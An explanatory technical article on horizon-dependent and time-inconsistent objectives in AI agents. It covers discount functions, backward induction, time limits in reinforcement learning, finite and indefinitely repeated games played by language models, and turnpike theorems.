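# Horizon-dependent and time-inconsistent objectives in AI agents and planning systems

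## Horizons, policies and what it means to keep to a plan

An agent, whether a person or a program, that makes a series of decisions has to settle how much the future counts. Its objective is horizon-dependent if the best action now changes with how far ahead the agent counts consequences, or with how many decisions it has left. Its objective is time-inconsistent if the agent later no longer wants to carry out its earlier plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. People often confuse the two because, to an observer, both look like a change in behaviour over time. A tenant who stops repainting the flat a month before the lease ends has a horizon-dependent objective, and probably meant to stop all along. Time-inconsistency is what we see in a smoker who decides every Sunday to quit the following Sunday.

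Economists and control theorists came to the subject separately. In 1937 Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted utility model, in which a person values a plan by a weighted sum of its rewards, usually giving earlier rewards more weight. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) starts from that model and from a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz, who worked out which weights let a person keep to a plan. Richard Bellman meanwhile developed dynamic programming, a family of methods for problems with many successive decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) dates dynamic programming to a 1952 paper and still builds on its equations. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Control theorists call the agent a controller and its environment a plant, and they use costs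 instead of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. An example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. Its possible actions each hour are to search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or return to its dock and recharge. Each action brings a reward, such as the number of cans collected, with a penalty if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot. Actions also lead to transitions between states, each with a certain probability. For example, an hour of searching may drain the battery, and an hour on the dock fills it.

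"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh call the state a "sufficient summary" of the history. If the battery wears out with age, "high" is no longer a sufficient summary, and the designer has to add the battery's age to the state.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not the date. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* solves the can-collecting problem with adjustable parameters. With its basic settings, the best stationary policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. When a transition probability is set to 0.9, searching is best in both states.

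A policy may also depend on the time step. Chen and colleagues write a stationary policy as a single function of the state, and a policy for a task of H steps as a list of H functions, one for each step. Lattimore and Hutter use the most general version, in which a policy gives an action for every possible history. Such a policy is more than a fixed schedule of actions, because it also covers histories that never occur.

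### How an agent weighs the future

To compare policies, the agent reduces each stream of rewards to a single number called the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by a weight. The weights make up the agent's discount function. Most reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting, in which the weights shrink at every step by the same factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic and chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. γ can also be interpreted as a survival probability, because the agent acts as if the interaction had probability 1 − γ of ending at each step.

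The horizon is how far into the future an agent counts consequences when it chooses. An agent that discounts exponentially has an infinite horizon, because its weights never reach zero. Chen and colleagues therefore speak of an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as the time scale over which rewards still matter. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

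Other agents ignore all rewards after a certain date, and it matters whether that date is fixed or moves forward as time passes. In the table below, k is the date when the agent evaluates rewards and t is the date when a reward arrives. The formulas are from Lattimore and Hutter, except that the exponential weights are rescaled. They call a fixed deadline a "fixed lifetime" and a moving horizon a "constant horizon".

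| Discount function | Weight on a reward at date t, seen from date k |
|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), where a larger κ means more impatience |
| Fixed deadline at date m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 |
| Moving horizon of length H | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 |

The formula for the fixed deadline does not contain k. Friday's reward counts the same on Monday as on Thursday. The other weights depend on the delay t − k, so they start afresh from each new present, and the weight on Friday's reward changes as Friday comes closer. (Among weights of this re-anchored sort, Strotz's result singles out the exponential ones as harmless.)

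The number of steps left is the number of decisions that remain before a fixed end, which is different from the horizon. The two shrink together under a fixed deadline, but an agent with a moving horizon always looks the same distance ahead, and there may be no end at all. Researchers use these terms loosely. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use "horizon length" for the number of steps in an episode, the period over which a training process adds up reward.

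### Deadlines, moving horizons and replaced rewards

Suppose the can-collecting robot goes out of service at six o'clock. The numbers here are invented to show the effect. Searching for an hour on a high battery brings in three cans, waiting for an hour brings in one, and recharging brings in none. Searching on a low battery is equally likely to bring in three cans or run the battery flat. A flat battery counts as a loss of three cans, and the rescuer then recharges the robot.

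At five o'clock, with a low battery, the robot does best to wait. Waiting brings one can for certain, searching is equally likely to gain or lose three, and recharging is useless because no hours are left to use the charge. At four o'clock, also with a low battery, it does best to recharge, because a high battery is worth three cans in the last hour. Waiting through both hours would bring two cans, and searching at four would bring two on average. The best action differs between the two hours even though the state is the same. But the plan made at four already includes waiting if the battery is low at five, and recalculating at five gives the same answer. Backward induction, which works from the last step to the first, produces plans of this kind.

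Now suppose there is no closing time and the robot counts only cans collected in the current hour and the next two. At one o'clock it will have to choose between picking up one can from a nearby bin immediately and setting off for a storeroom to collect two cans at three. At noon, three o'clock is out of range, so the robot plans to use the nearby bin. At one, three o'clock is in range, so it chooses the storeroom. Its choice changes because the weights it gives to each hour have changed, even though the cans and distances are the same and it has learned nothing new. If it had counted every can up to a fixed closing time of six, it would have chosen the storeroom at both noon and one o'clock.

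Hyperbolic weights can also make an agent abandon its plan, usually for an earlier reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. With κ = 0.2 per day, the larger sum is at first worth 15.3 and the smaller 14.3, but 30 days later the larger is worth 91.7 and the smaller 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver who always means to put money aside for retirement but, as each opportunity to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence.

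A planner can also postpone an action forever. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who weighs the cost of quitting against a painful death. The smoker decides that the best time to quit is somewhat later, reaches the same conclusion when that time comes, and never quits. This smoker is a naive planner, one who ignores the disagreement of later selves. A sophisticated planner predicts that disagreement and looks for a plan that no later self will want to abandon.

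A plan may also lapse because someone replaces the reward function. Suppose the robot plans on Tuesday to search all week, but on Wednesday the office manager reprograms it to value quiet corridors instead of cans. The robot would stop searching with any of the discount weights in the table, because it now judges every day by a new standard, including the days it has already planned. If the agent knows about a change in advance, a single objective can cover it. For example, if cans are worth double on Fridays, the robot can plan for Friday from Monday on. Chen and colleagues' model of finite tasks allows for such changes by letting rewards and transitions differ at every step.

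These cases can be distinguished by having the agent rank two outcomes with fixed dates, once early and once late. An agent with a fixed deadline gives the same ranking both times. An agent with a moving horizon may reverse its ranking, but the reward it assigns to each outcome on the day it occurs stays the same. If the reward function has been replaced, that reward changes too.

### Changing a plan on new evidence

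Someone who sets out for the beach and turns back at the first thunder is not being inconsistent, because their plan, even if unstated, was to turn back if there was thunder. Lattimore and Hutter's definition of time consistency allows for this. It requires that, at every history the agent might reach, the policy that was best by the earlier weights and the policy that is best by the later weights choose the same action. The comparison holds the history fixed, including the thunder, and varies only the date whose weights the agent applies.

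The same goes for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. Murphy describes how such an agent keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The policy takes this belief as part of its input, so an agent can act differently on Thursday because its belief has changed and still be following Monday's policy exactly.

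*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) gives a case in which ordinary caution looks like hyperbolic impatience. A student in an experiment does not fully trust the experimenter to pay, and so chooses money today over somewhat more money in a week. The same student is willing to wait from week four to week five, on the assumption that an experimenter who is still reliable in week four will be reliable in week five. If the money is there in week four, the student waits the extra week as planned, because the preference for money today came from the risk of not being paid, which the plan had already taken into account.

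One check is to ask whether the planner, told at the start what the agent knows now, would have endorsed the change. It would have in the thunder example, but in the $100 example the agent has learned nothing new that could justify the change. The check fails only when something happens to which the agent had assigned zero probability, because Bayes' rule then gives no revised belief and the old plan may contain no instruction for that event.

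### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy's main conceptual contribution was to separate three properties that much of the earlier work had conflated. Each concerns how an agent ranks dated payments, such as $100 on one day against $110 on a later one. Both the dates of the payments and the date on which the agent judges them can shift.

- Stationarity: shift both payments by the same number of days and keep the date of judgement. The ranking stays the same.
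- Time invariance: shift the payments and the date of judgement together. The ranking stays the same, so only the time counted from the moment of judgement matters. Halevy calls this "stopwatch time".
- Time consistency: keep the payments where they are and shift only the date of judgement. The ranking stays the same.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent is time invariant and time consistent, and today prefers $110 in six days to $100 in five. Time invariance means it will have the same preference ten days from now, between payments that are then six and five days away. Time consistency means it already has that preference today, when those payments are 16 and 15 days away. Delaying both payments by ten days therefore leaves its preference unchanged, as stationarity requires. The other two implications can be proved similarly.

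It follows that no agent can lack exactly one of the three properties. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) draws the practical consequence that an agent with one property but not another must also lack the third.

| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts every day by the same factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Counts payments only up to a fixed deadline | no | no | yes |
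| Discounts hyperbolically | no | yes | no |
| Discounts all future days at 1% a day until February, then unexpectedly at 20% | yes | no | no |

In the deadline case, the agent counts only payments that arrive before day 10. On day 0 it prefers $110 on day 6 to $100 on day 5, but $100 on day 9 to $110 on day 10, so it is not stationary. On day 4 it prefers $100 in five days (day 9) to $110 in six (day 10), the reverse of its day 0 preference between the same delays, so it is not time invariant. But it prefers $100 on day 9 to $110 on day 10 whenever it is asked.

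Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, restate the properties for whole streams of consumption. They recall that the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationarity in 1960, later warned that it applies only to the ordering that guides present decisions. It doesn't determine how the agent will rank things next year. The word "stationary" can also mislead because a stationary policy, which is a rule for acting that ignores the date, has little to do with stationary preferences, which are a pattern in how an agent ranks delayed payments.

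The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time invariance requires more than unchanging tastes. Suppose someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running, had none yesterday, and is certain to have some nine days from now. This person wants wine today but does not want it in ten days. On day 10, after wine on day 9, they still do not want wine that day. Their earlier and later selves agree and their tastes have not changed, yet both stationarity and time invariance fail, because a ranking of isolated outcomes leaves out what comes before and after them. Time invariance also fails under Millner and Heal's definition, which does not allow past consumption to affect a time-invariant agent's ranking of the future. A Markov decision process can represent the case by including "had wine yesterday" in the state, so that a single unchanging reward function describes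 the drinker's tastes on every day.

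## Why the best action depends on the steps left

Bellman's dynamic programming finds an optimal policy for any problem with a fixed end. That policy can depend on the time left, as it does for the can-collecting robot, which recharges a low battery at four o'clock but not at five. The method relies on his principle of optimality: whatever an agent does first, and whatever state results, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from that state on. Otherwise the agent could improve the whole plan by replacing the rest with something better.

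The principle breaks a long problem into one-step problems. Let Vₙ(s) be the most reward that an agent in state s can expect to collect with n steps left. Then

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + E Vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with V₀(s) = 0,

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states that might come next. V₀ is zero because nothing after the end counts. The formula leaves out discounting, which would simply multiply the last term by γ.

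Backward induction applies this formula from the end. With one step left, the agent finds the action with the highest immediate reward in each state and records that reward as V₁. With two steps left, it adds to each action's immediate reward the V₁ of the state the action leads to, picks the highest sum and records it as V₂. It repeats this until it reaches the present. This produces a table of the best action for every state and number of steps left, including states the agent never expects to visit.

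Computing the table takes little computation. Twenty steps with two possible actions each allow over a million sequences, but backward induction needs only twenty passes through the states. Huang, Singh and colleagues used the method in *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) for an agent that draws energy from a stream of quantum systems. Their best policy sometimes accepts less energy from one system to learn about the source, which helps with later systems. With only one system left, the agent would have no later system on which to use that information, so it would have no reason to make the sacrifice. Such end effects matter less as the stream gets longer.

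### The workshop example

Suppose a workshop starts in state W. At each step its manager can sell the current product, which earns 3 and leaves the workshop in W, or upgrade the machines, which earns nothing and moves the workshop to state U. In U the workshop earns 5 per step, so U is worth 5n with n steps left. The recursion then gives the following values for W.

| Steps left | Sell now | Upgrade now | Best action |
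|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | sell |
| 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | sell |
| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 0 + 10 = 10 | upgrade |
| 4 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 0 + 15 = 15 | upgrade |

An upgrade costs one step's sales, worth 3, and adds 2 in sales at every later step, so it increases total sales only if at least two steps follow it.

No policy that ignores the steps left is optimal for both two and three steps. Always selling earns 9 over three steps when 10 is possible, and always upgrading earns 5 over two steps when 6 is possible. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because any chance of upgrading lowers the expected two-step total and any chance of selling first lowers the expected three-step total.

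The manager is still time-consistent, for the same reason as the robot with a closing time. With three steps left, the manager plans to upgrade now, and to sell if the workshop is still in W with two steps left. If a power cut blocks the upgrade and the workshop stays in W, the manager sells as planned, though an observer might think the manager has lost confidence in the upgrade.

The policy becomes stationary again if the state includes the number of steps left. The states (W, 3), (W, 2) and (W, 1) then replace W, and every action lowers the number by one. The policy "upgrade in (W, 3), sell in (W, 2) and (W, 1)" depends only on the current state. However, this makes the problem larger, since the number of states grows in proportion to the number of steps.

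### Learners that cannot see the clock

Control theorists have long known that when a task has a time limit, the state should include the time remaining. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that reinforcement learning researchers and the designers of their popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this. Researchers trained programs in episodes of fixed length without giving them an input that showed how much of the episode remained.

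Such a learner cannot distinguish U with two steps left from U with one, although the first is worth 10 and the second 5. Many algorithms estimate a state's value by bootstrapping, or adding the reward just received to their current estimate for the next state. When the episode ends there is no next state, so they use the reward alone. A learner without a clock therefore gets conflicting targets for the same state and learns an average that is wrong at both times. The average also changes with the learner's behaviour. If an agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, the episode ends on one in T visits to that state, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there.

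In one of Pardo and colleagues' toy problems, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, and every further step in the trap costs 1. With a clock, the agent can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. Without one, in any episode of three or more steps, it can do no better than stay put and earn nothing. (In a two-step episode it could toss a coin at each step and average 0.25.)

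In another problem, a car is behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. If we assume the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases, the recursion shows that the best choice one place from the exit depends on the steps left. With one step left, overtaking is better, because it gets the car out with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for queueing. With two steps left, queueing first is better, because it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first. The time-aware agents in the experiment learned to adapt their choice to the steps left. The other agents learned a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position, and these mixtures varied between training runs.

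Pardo and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. The input improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. With γ at 0.99, the version without it often kept pace at first and then levelled off. As agents improved, they reached the time limit more often and so met more of the conflicting targets. With γ at 1, the version without the input often failed badly. In 300-step episodes with a one-legged hopping robot, the time-aware agent learned a "photo finish", throwing itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

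Diving at the finish makes sense only if the episode really ends there. Often the designer wants the robot to hop indefinitely, and cuts episodes short only to give it more varied experience. Giving the robot a clock would then train the wrong behavior, and so would treating the cut-off as a real ending. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues propose to keep bootstrapping at the cut-off. The target is the reward alone if the robot falls over, but if only the timer has run out, it also includes the estimated value of the state the robot was about to continue from.

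Suppose the workshop will run indefinitely with γ at 0.9, but training episodes stop after two steps. A learner that treats the stop as the end of the task learns to sell. A learner that bootstraps through the stop learns to upgrade at once, because it values U at 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, which makes upgrading immediately worth 45 and selling once before upgrading worth 43.5.

Pardo and colleagues compared the three treatments in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and episodes lasted three steps. The standard learner headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time. The learner with a clock headed for the nearest goal only when it could arrive in time, and otherwise stayed put. The learner that bootstrapped through the cut-off headed for the larger reward. The hopping robot, trained with the same bootstrapping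 in episodes of only 200 steps, kept going for at least a million steps, or two hours.

Pardo and colleagues suggest why agents that weren't told how much time was left had often performed reasonably well. Time limits may be so long that the agent rarely reaches them, or something the agent can observe, such as the distance covered, may indicate how much time has passed. Heavy discounting also makes the problem harder to notice.

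### Cooperation before a known last round

Two agents that know when their interaction will end may stop cooperating long before then. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had language models play a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

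Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that cooperating then won't lead to cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related game in which a donor gives up some of its own payoff to help someone else. Once defection is certain in every later round, the donor's future payoff no longer depends on what it does now, so helping only leaves it worse off. Extra steps eventually made the workshop's upgrade worthwhile, but these players would defect in every round even if they knew there would be a thousand.

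The conclusion depends on what each player expects of the other. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who is sure the other will use it does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting throughout. Cooperation breaks down earlier only if each player expects the other to plan for the end as well, and believes the other expects the same of them.

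People only partly follow backward induction in repeated games with a known last round. *SODE* (2026) cites experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey and colleagues (2018) in which cooperation often collapsed near the end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that 10 to 20% of people's final-round choices are typically still cooperative.

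Some theorists have changed the equilibrium concept instead. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player considers a "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, and chooses a single probability of following it in every round. A player therefore cannot plan to defect in the last round alone. If a player has a small probability of departing from the strategy in each round, the first departure is about equally likely to come in any round, so in a game of H rounds it is followed by an average of (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment. With the payoffs above, full cooperation is an equilibrium in this sense in games of three or more rounds. The result relies entirely on ruling out the last-round defection from which backward induction starts.

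Affonso tested 25 language models in games that they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. This is close to the best response to a partner who reciprocates, and it corresponds to one of the ten steps of backward induction. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round one and 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. These figures are a poor guide to newer models, since he also found large differences between generations of models from the same company.

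Smaller models may not track the round at all, even if they respond to whether the game is finite. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models of the Qwen 2.5 family divide 20 tokens per round between themselves and a shared pot. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it described a finite one. But announcing the last round in the prompt changed its contribution at only one sampling temperature.

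### When nobody knows which round is last

If the game instead continues with probability δ after every round, there is no fixed last round to reason back from, and the expected future is the same from every round. When both players use the grim strategy, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) points. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is at least 1/2.

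An uncertain end date does not by itself stop cooperation from unravelling. If both players know that the game cannot last beyond round 15, they would defect in round 15 if they reached it, and cooperation unravels backwards from there. What players know about the end matters more than the actual length. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models with the backward-induction answer for a 15-round game, but the prompts did not specify when the game would end. The corrected version drops that benchmark and treats the models' cooperation rate of around 90% as a finding about their behaviour, not a mistake.

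When players don't know which round will be the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can permanent defection. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play against GPT-5.2 with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With their payoffs, a 35% chance would have been enough to sustain cooperation through the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication, and in 84% when they could chat with the model once before each game.

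In several experiments, researchers have varied the chance of another round and told language models what it was. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each match had a 10, 25 or 75% chance of ending after every round. By the calculation above, the grim strategy can sustain cooperation at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's remained highly cooperative even where they lost many points by it. The models often mentioned the horizon in their written reasons, but their reasoning about it was not always sound. In one match Gemini cited a 25% chance of ending as a reason to take points quickly, and defected. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation would have earned more on average.

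Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, make a cleaner comparison by using six language models to repeat a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. For each continuation probability, they included a game with a fixed number of rounds equal to the expected length at that probability. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| What the players knew | People | Language models |
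|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The first two rows describe the same game, and people treated them alike. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability, even though that probability was zero. Most of the gap came from two Claude models. When the probability rose from 50% to 75%, people cooperated more and the models did not, though the models' payoffs put the threshold for the grim strategy at about 54%. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise found that the continuation probability had little effect on how much language models cooperated in repeated games.

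An October 2026 experiment found that the effect of expecting another round varied by game. Liu, Du and colleagues (*Coopshift*, 2026) showed small open-weight models identical records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. When another round was likely, restraint rose from 44 to 59% in a game about sharing a limited resource, but cooperation rose only from 61 to 64% in a version of the prisoner's dilemma and barely changed in a public goods game. The second prompt also told the models to maximise long-run points and said that their actions would be shown in later rounds, so the probability alone may not explain these changes.

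The weak response may be partly because a model choosing its next move does not work out how that move will affect later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B in a prisoner's dilemma that lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, play never followed the cooperative path when the model chose directly or predicted only the opponent's next move. It followed that path 99.5% of the time when a procedure had the model guess the opponent's whole strategy and simulate the rounds ahead.

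## When one policy is optimal for every horizon

In general, no stationary policy is optimal for every finite horizon, as the workshop showed. But if a task never ends and the agent discounts exponentially, one stationary policy is optimal from every date. If the task ends, the agent can usually follow such a policy until the last few steps. In some special problems, the best action is the same however many steps are left.

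### Tasks with no last step

An agent that discounts exponentially in an endless task is in much the same position as players whose game always has the same chance of another round. Its return splits into the first reward and everything after it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the return that the agent will try to maximise at the next step. So whenever it is in state s, on any date, it faces the same possible futures with the same weights, and an action that is best there once is best there always. The number of steps left drops out of Bellman's recursion, which becomes

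V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ].

Piunovskiy (2021) recalls in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* why this equation has exactly one solution. Putting a guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times the previous largest error, so repeating the step brings the guess closer to the true values. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state is then optimal.

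In the workshop, upgrading now yields rewards of 0, 5, 5, 5 and so on, while selling once before upgrading yields 3, 0, 5, 5 and so on. The delay gains 3 now and loses 5 one step later, so upgrading now is better exactly when 5γ > 3, or γ > 0.6. A manager who waits faces the same comparison at the next step, so the best policy is to upgrade immediately if γ > 0.6 and never upgrade if γ < 0.6. Comparing total discounted values gives the same threshold, since upgrading now is worth 5γ/(1 − γ) and selling forever is worth 3/(1 − γ).

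Exponential discounting alone does not make one policy optimal for every horizon. If the workshop closes on a fixed date, a manager with a discount factor γ of 0.9 still sells in the last two steps.

### Far from a fixed end

In 1968 Jeremy Shapiro proved that, with discounting, an agent far enough from the end can act as if there were no end. Such results are called turnpike theorems. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains that the name comes from how the best path over a long period looks when drawn. It resembles a highway between cities, with an entrance ramp at the start and an exit ramp at the finish.

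*Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) defines the turnpike integer N as the smallest number such that, with N or more steps left, every best first action is also a best action for the endless task. Comparing the finite and endless tasks gives a bound on N.

Let R be the size of the largest reward available in one step. The rewards that an n-step task leaves out have a total weight of γⁿ/(1 − γ), so its value differs from that of the endless task by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ). The same limit applies to the value of any particular first action. Now let Δ be the smallest gap, in any state of the endless task, between the best action and the next best action that is not tied with it. Cutting the task short could lower the value of the better action and raise that of the worse one, so the ranking is safe once twice the error is smaller than the gap:

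2γⁿR/(1 − γ) < Δ, or n > log(2R/((1 − γ)Δ)) / log(1/γ).

In the workshop at γ = 0.9, upgrading at once is worth 45 and selling first is worth 43.5, so Δ is 1.5. With R = 5, the bound guarantees that upgrading is best with 40 or more steps left. The actual N is 3. With two steps left, selling is worth 5.7 and upgrading 4.5, but with three steps left, upgrading is worth 8.55 and selling 8.13. The bound is loose because it allows for errors that push the two values in opposite directions, whereas here cutting the task short lowers both by similar amounts.

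N also depends on γ, sometimes sharply. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that in all but some exceptional problems N goes to infinity as γ approaches certain values. In the workshop the critical value is 0.6, where the gap Δ = 5γ − 3 is zero. N is 3 at γ = 0.9, 8 at 0.61, 12 at 0.601 and 17 at 0.6001. At 0.6 or below it drops to 1, because selling is then best with any number of steps left. If someone estimates γ from data and uses it to decide how far ahead to plan, a small error in γ could make the chosen distance far too short. Feinberg and He's results partly ease this problem, since a small shift in γ may reduce N, and N is at most the number of states for small enough discount factors.

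An agent loses little by ignoring the end of a task if the end is distant. If it follows the endless task's best policy for all n steps, it loses at most 2γⁿR/(1 − γ), by the same reasoning as before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 5, the loss over 100 steps is less than 0.003. The best actions in the remaining steps can still differ from that policy's, especially if the agent gets a final reward that depends on where it finishes.

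### When more steps never settle the matter

Without discounting, the best first action may keep changing as the horizon grows, however long it gets. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0 now, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Action b gives a reward of 1 now, then 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

| Steps after the choice | Total from a | Total from b | Better action |
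|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | a |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | b |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | a |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | b |

The pattern continues forever, with *a* better by 1 for odd numbers and *b* better by 1 for even ones. An agent that knows the end is about a million steps away still needs to know whether the exact number is odd or even. But a wrong guess loses at most 1, so the loss per step becomes negligible.

Over an endless task with any γ below 1, b is better by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In tasks that end, however, the alternation lasts longer the closer γ is to 1. Counting the choice itself as a step, a is still better with 28 steps left when γ is 0.9, and with 526 left when γ is 0.99.

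Discounting does not always stop the alternation either. If b's first payment is lowered from 1 to 2γ/(1 + γ), about 0.947 at γ = 0.9, the two actions are exactly equal in the endless task. In a task that ends, a is still better for odd lengths and b for even ones, though the margin shrinks as the task gets longer. The turnpike theorem still holds, because both actions are optimal for the endless task, but it does not guarantee that either is best at every length. Feinberg and He warn of such ties, as does Piunovskiy.

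The alternation occurs because a and b enter the two-step payment cycle at opposite points. Schweitzer and Federgruen's *The asymptotic behavior of undiscounted value iteration in Markov decision problems* gives the exact conditions under which the best n-step total, minus n times the long-run average reward, converges as n grows. When the first payment in the cycle is 2, this difference is 1 for odd n and 0 for even n, so it does not converge.

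Piunovskiy proves a turnpike theorem without discounting for problems in which an extra step eventually adds the same amount to the value of every state. With enough steps left, every optimal early decision belongs to a policy with the highest long-run reward per step. The theorem applies, for example, when the best average is the same from every starting state and no policy that achieves it has a fixed cycle. A little randomness can break a cycle. If each stage of the payment cycle has a 10% chance of repeating before the next one begins, action a is better whenever at least 11 steps follow the choice.

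Both a and b earn an average of 1 per step, so neither is a mistake in the long run. Piunovskiy also gives an example in which the best action keeps returning to one that the best long-run policy never uses. A counter starts at some height, and the task stops when it falls below zero. One move earns 2 and lowers the counter by 2. The other earns slightly more, say 2.05, but has a 10% chance of lowering the counter by 3 instead of 2. The first move earns 1 per unit of height and the second only 0.976, so the first would seem best from any great height. Isaac Sonin had conjectured this for a class of problems like this one.

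The first move is best from every even height above zero and the second from every odd height, however high the counter starts. Moving down by twos gives four payments from height 7 (at 7, 5, 3 and 1) and also four from height 6 (at 6, 4, 2 and 0). An agent that moves by twos therefore gains nothing from the extra unit at an odd height, so it can risk a drop of 3 for the higher payment. From an even height, a drop of 3 means one fewer payment later.

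Without a discount or a deadline, an agent can end up postponing its goal forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can move to a goal at any step and scores 1 if it ever gets there. Moving now has a value of 1, and so does staying put, because the agent can still move later. An agent that picks any action of maximal value may therefore stay put at every step and never score. Discounting would make waiting strictly worse than moving. The paper instead adds a countdown timer to the state and sets it to the shortest time in which the agent can still achieve the best score.

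### Policies that are best for every γ near 1

One way to rank policies for an endless task without discounting is to compare their long-run average reward per step. Rewards from a finite opening period don't affect this average. A manager who sells for a thousand steps before upgrading gets the same average, 5 per step, as one who upgrades at once.

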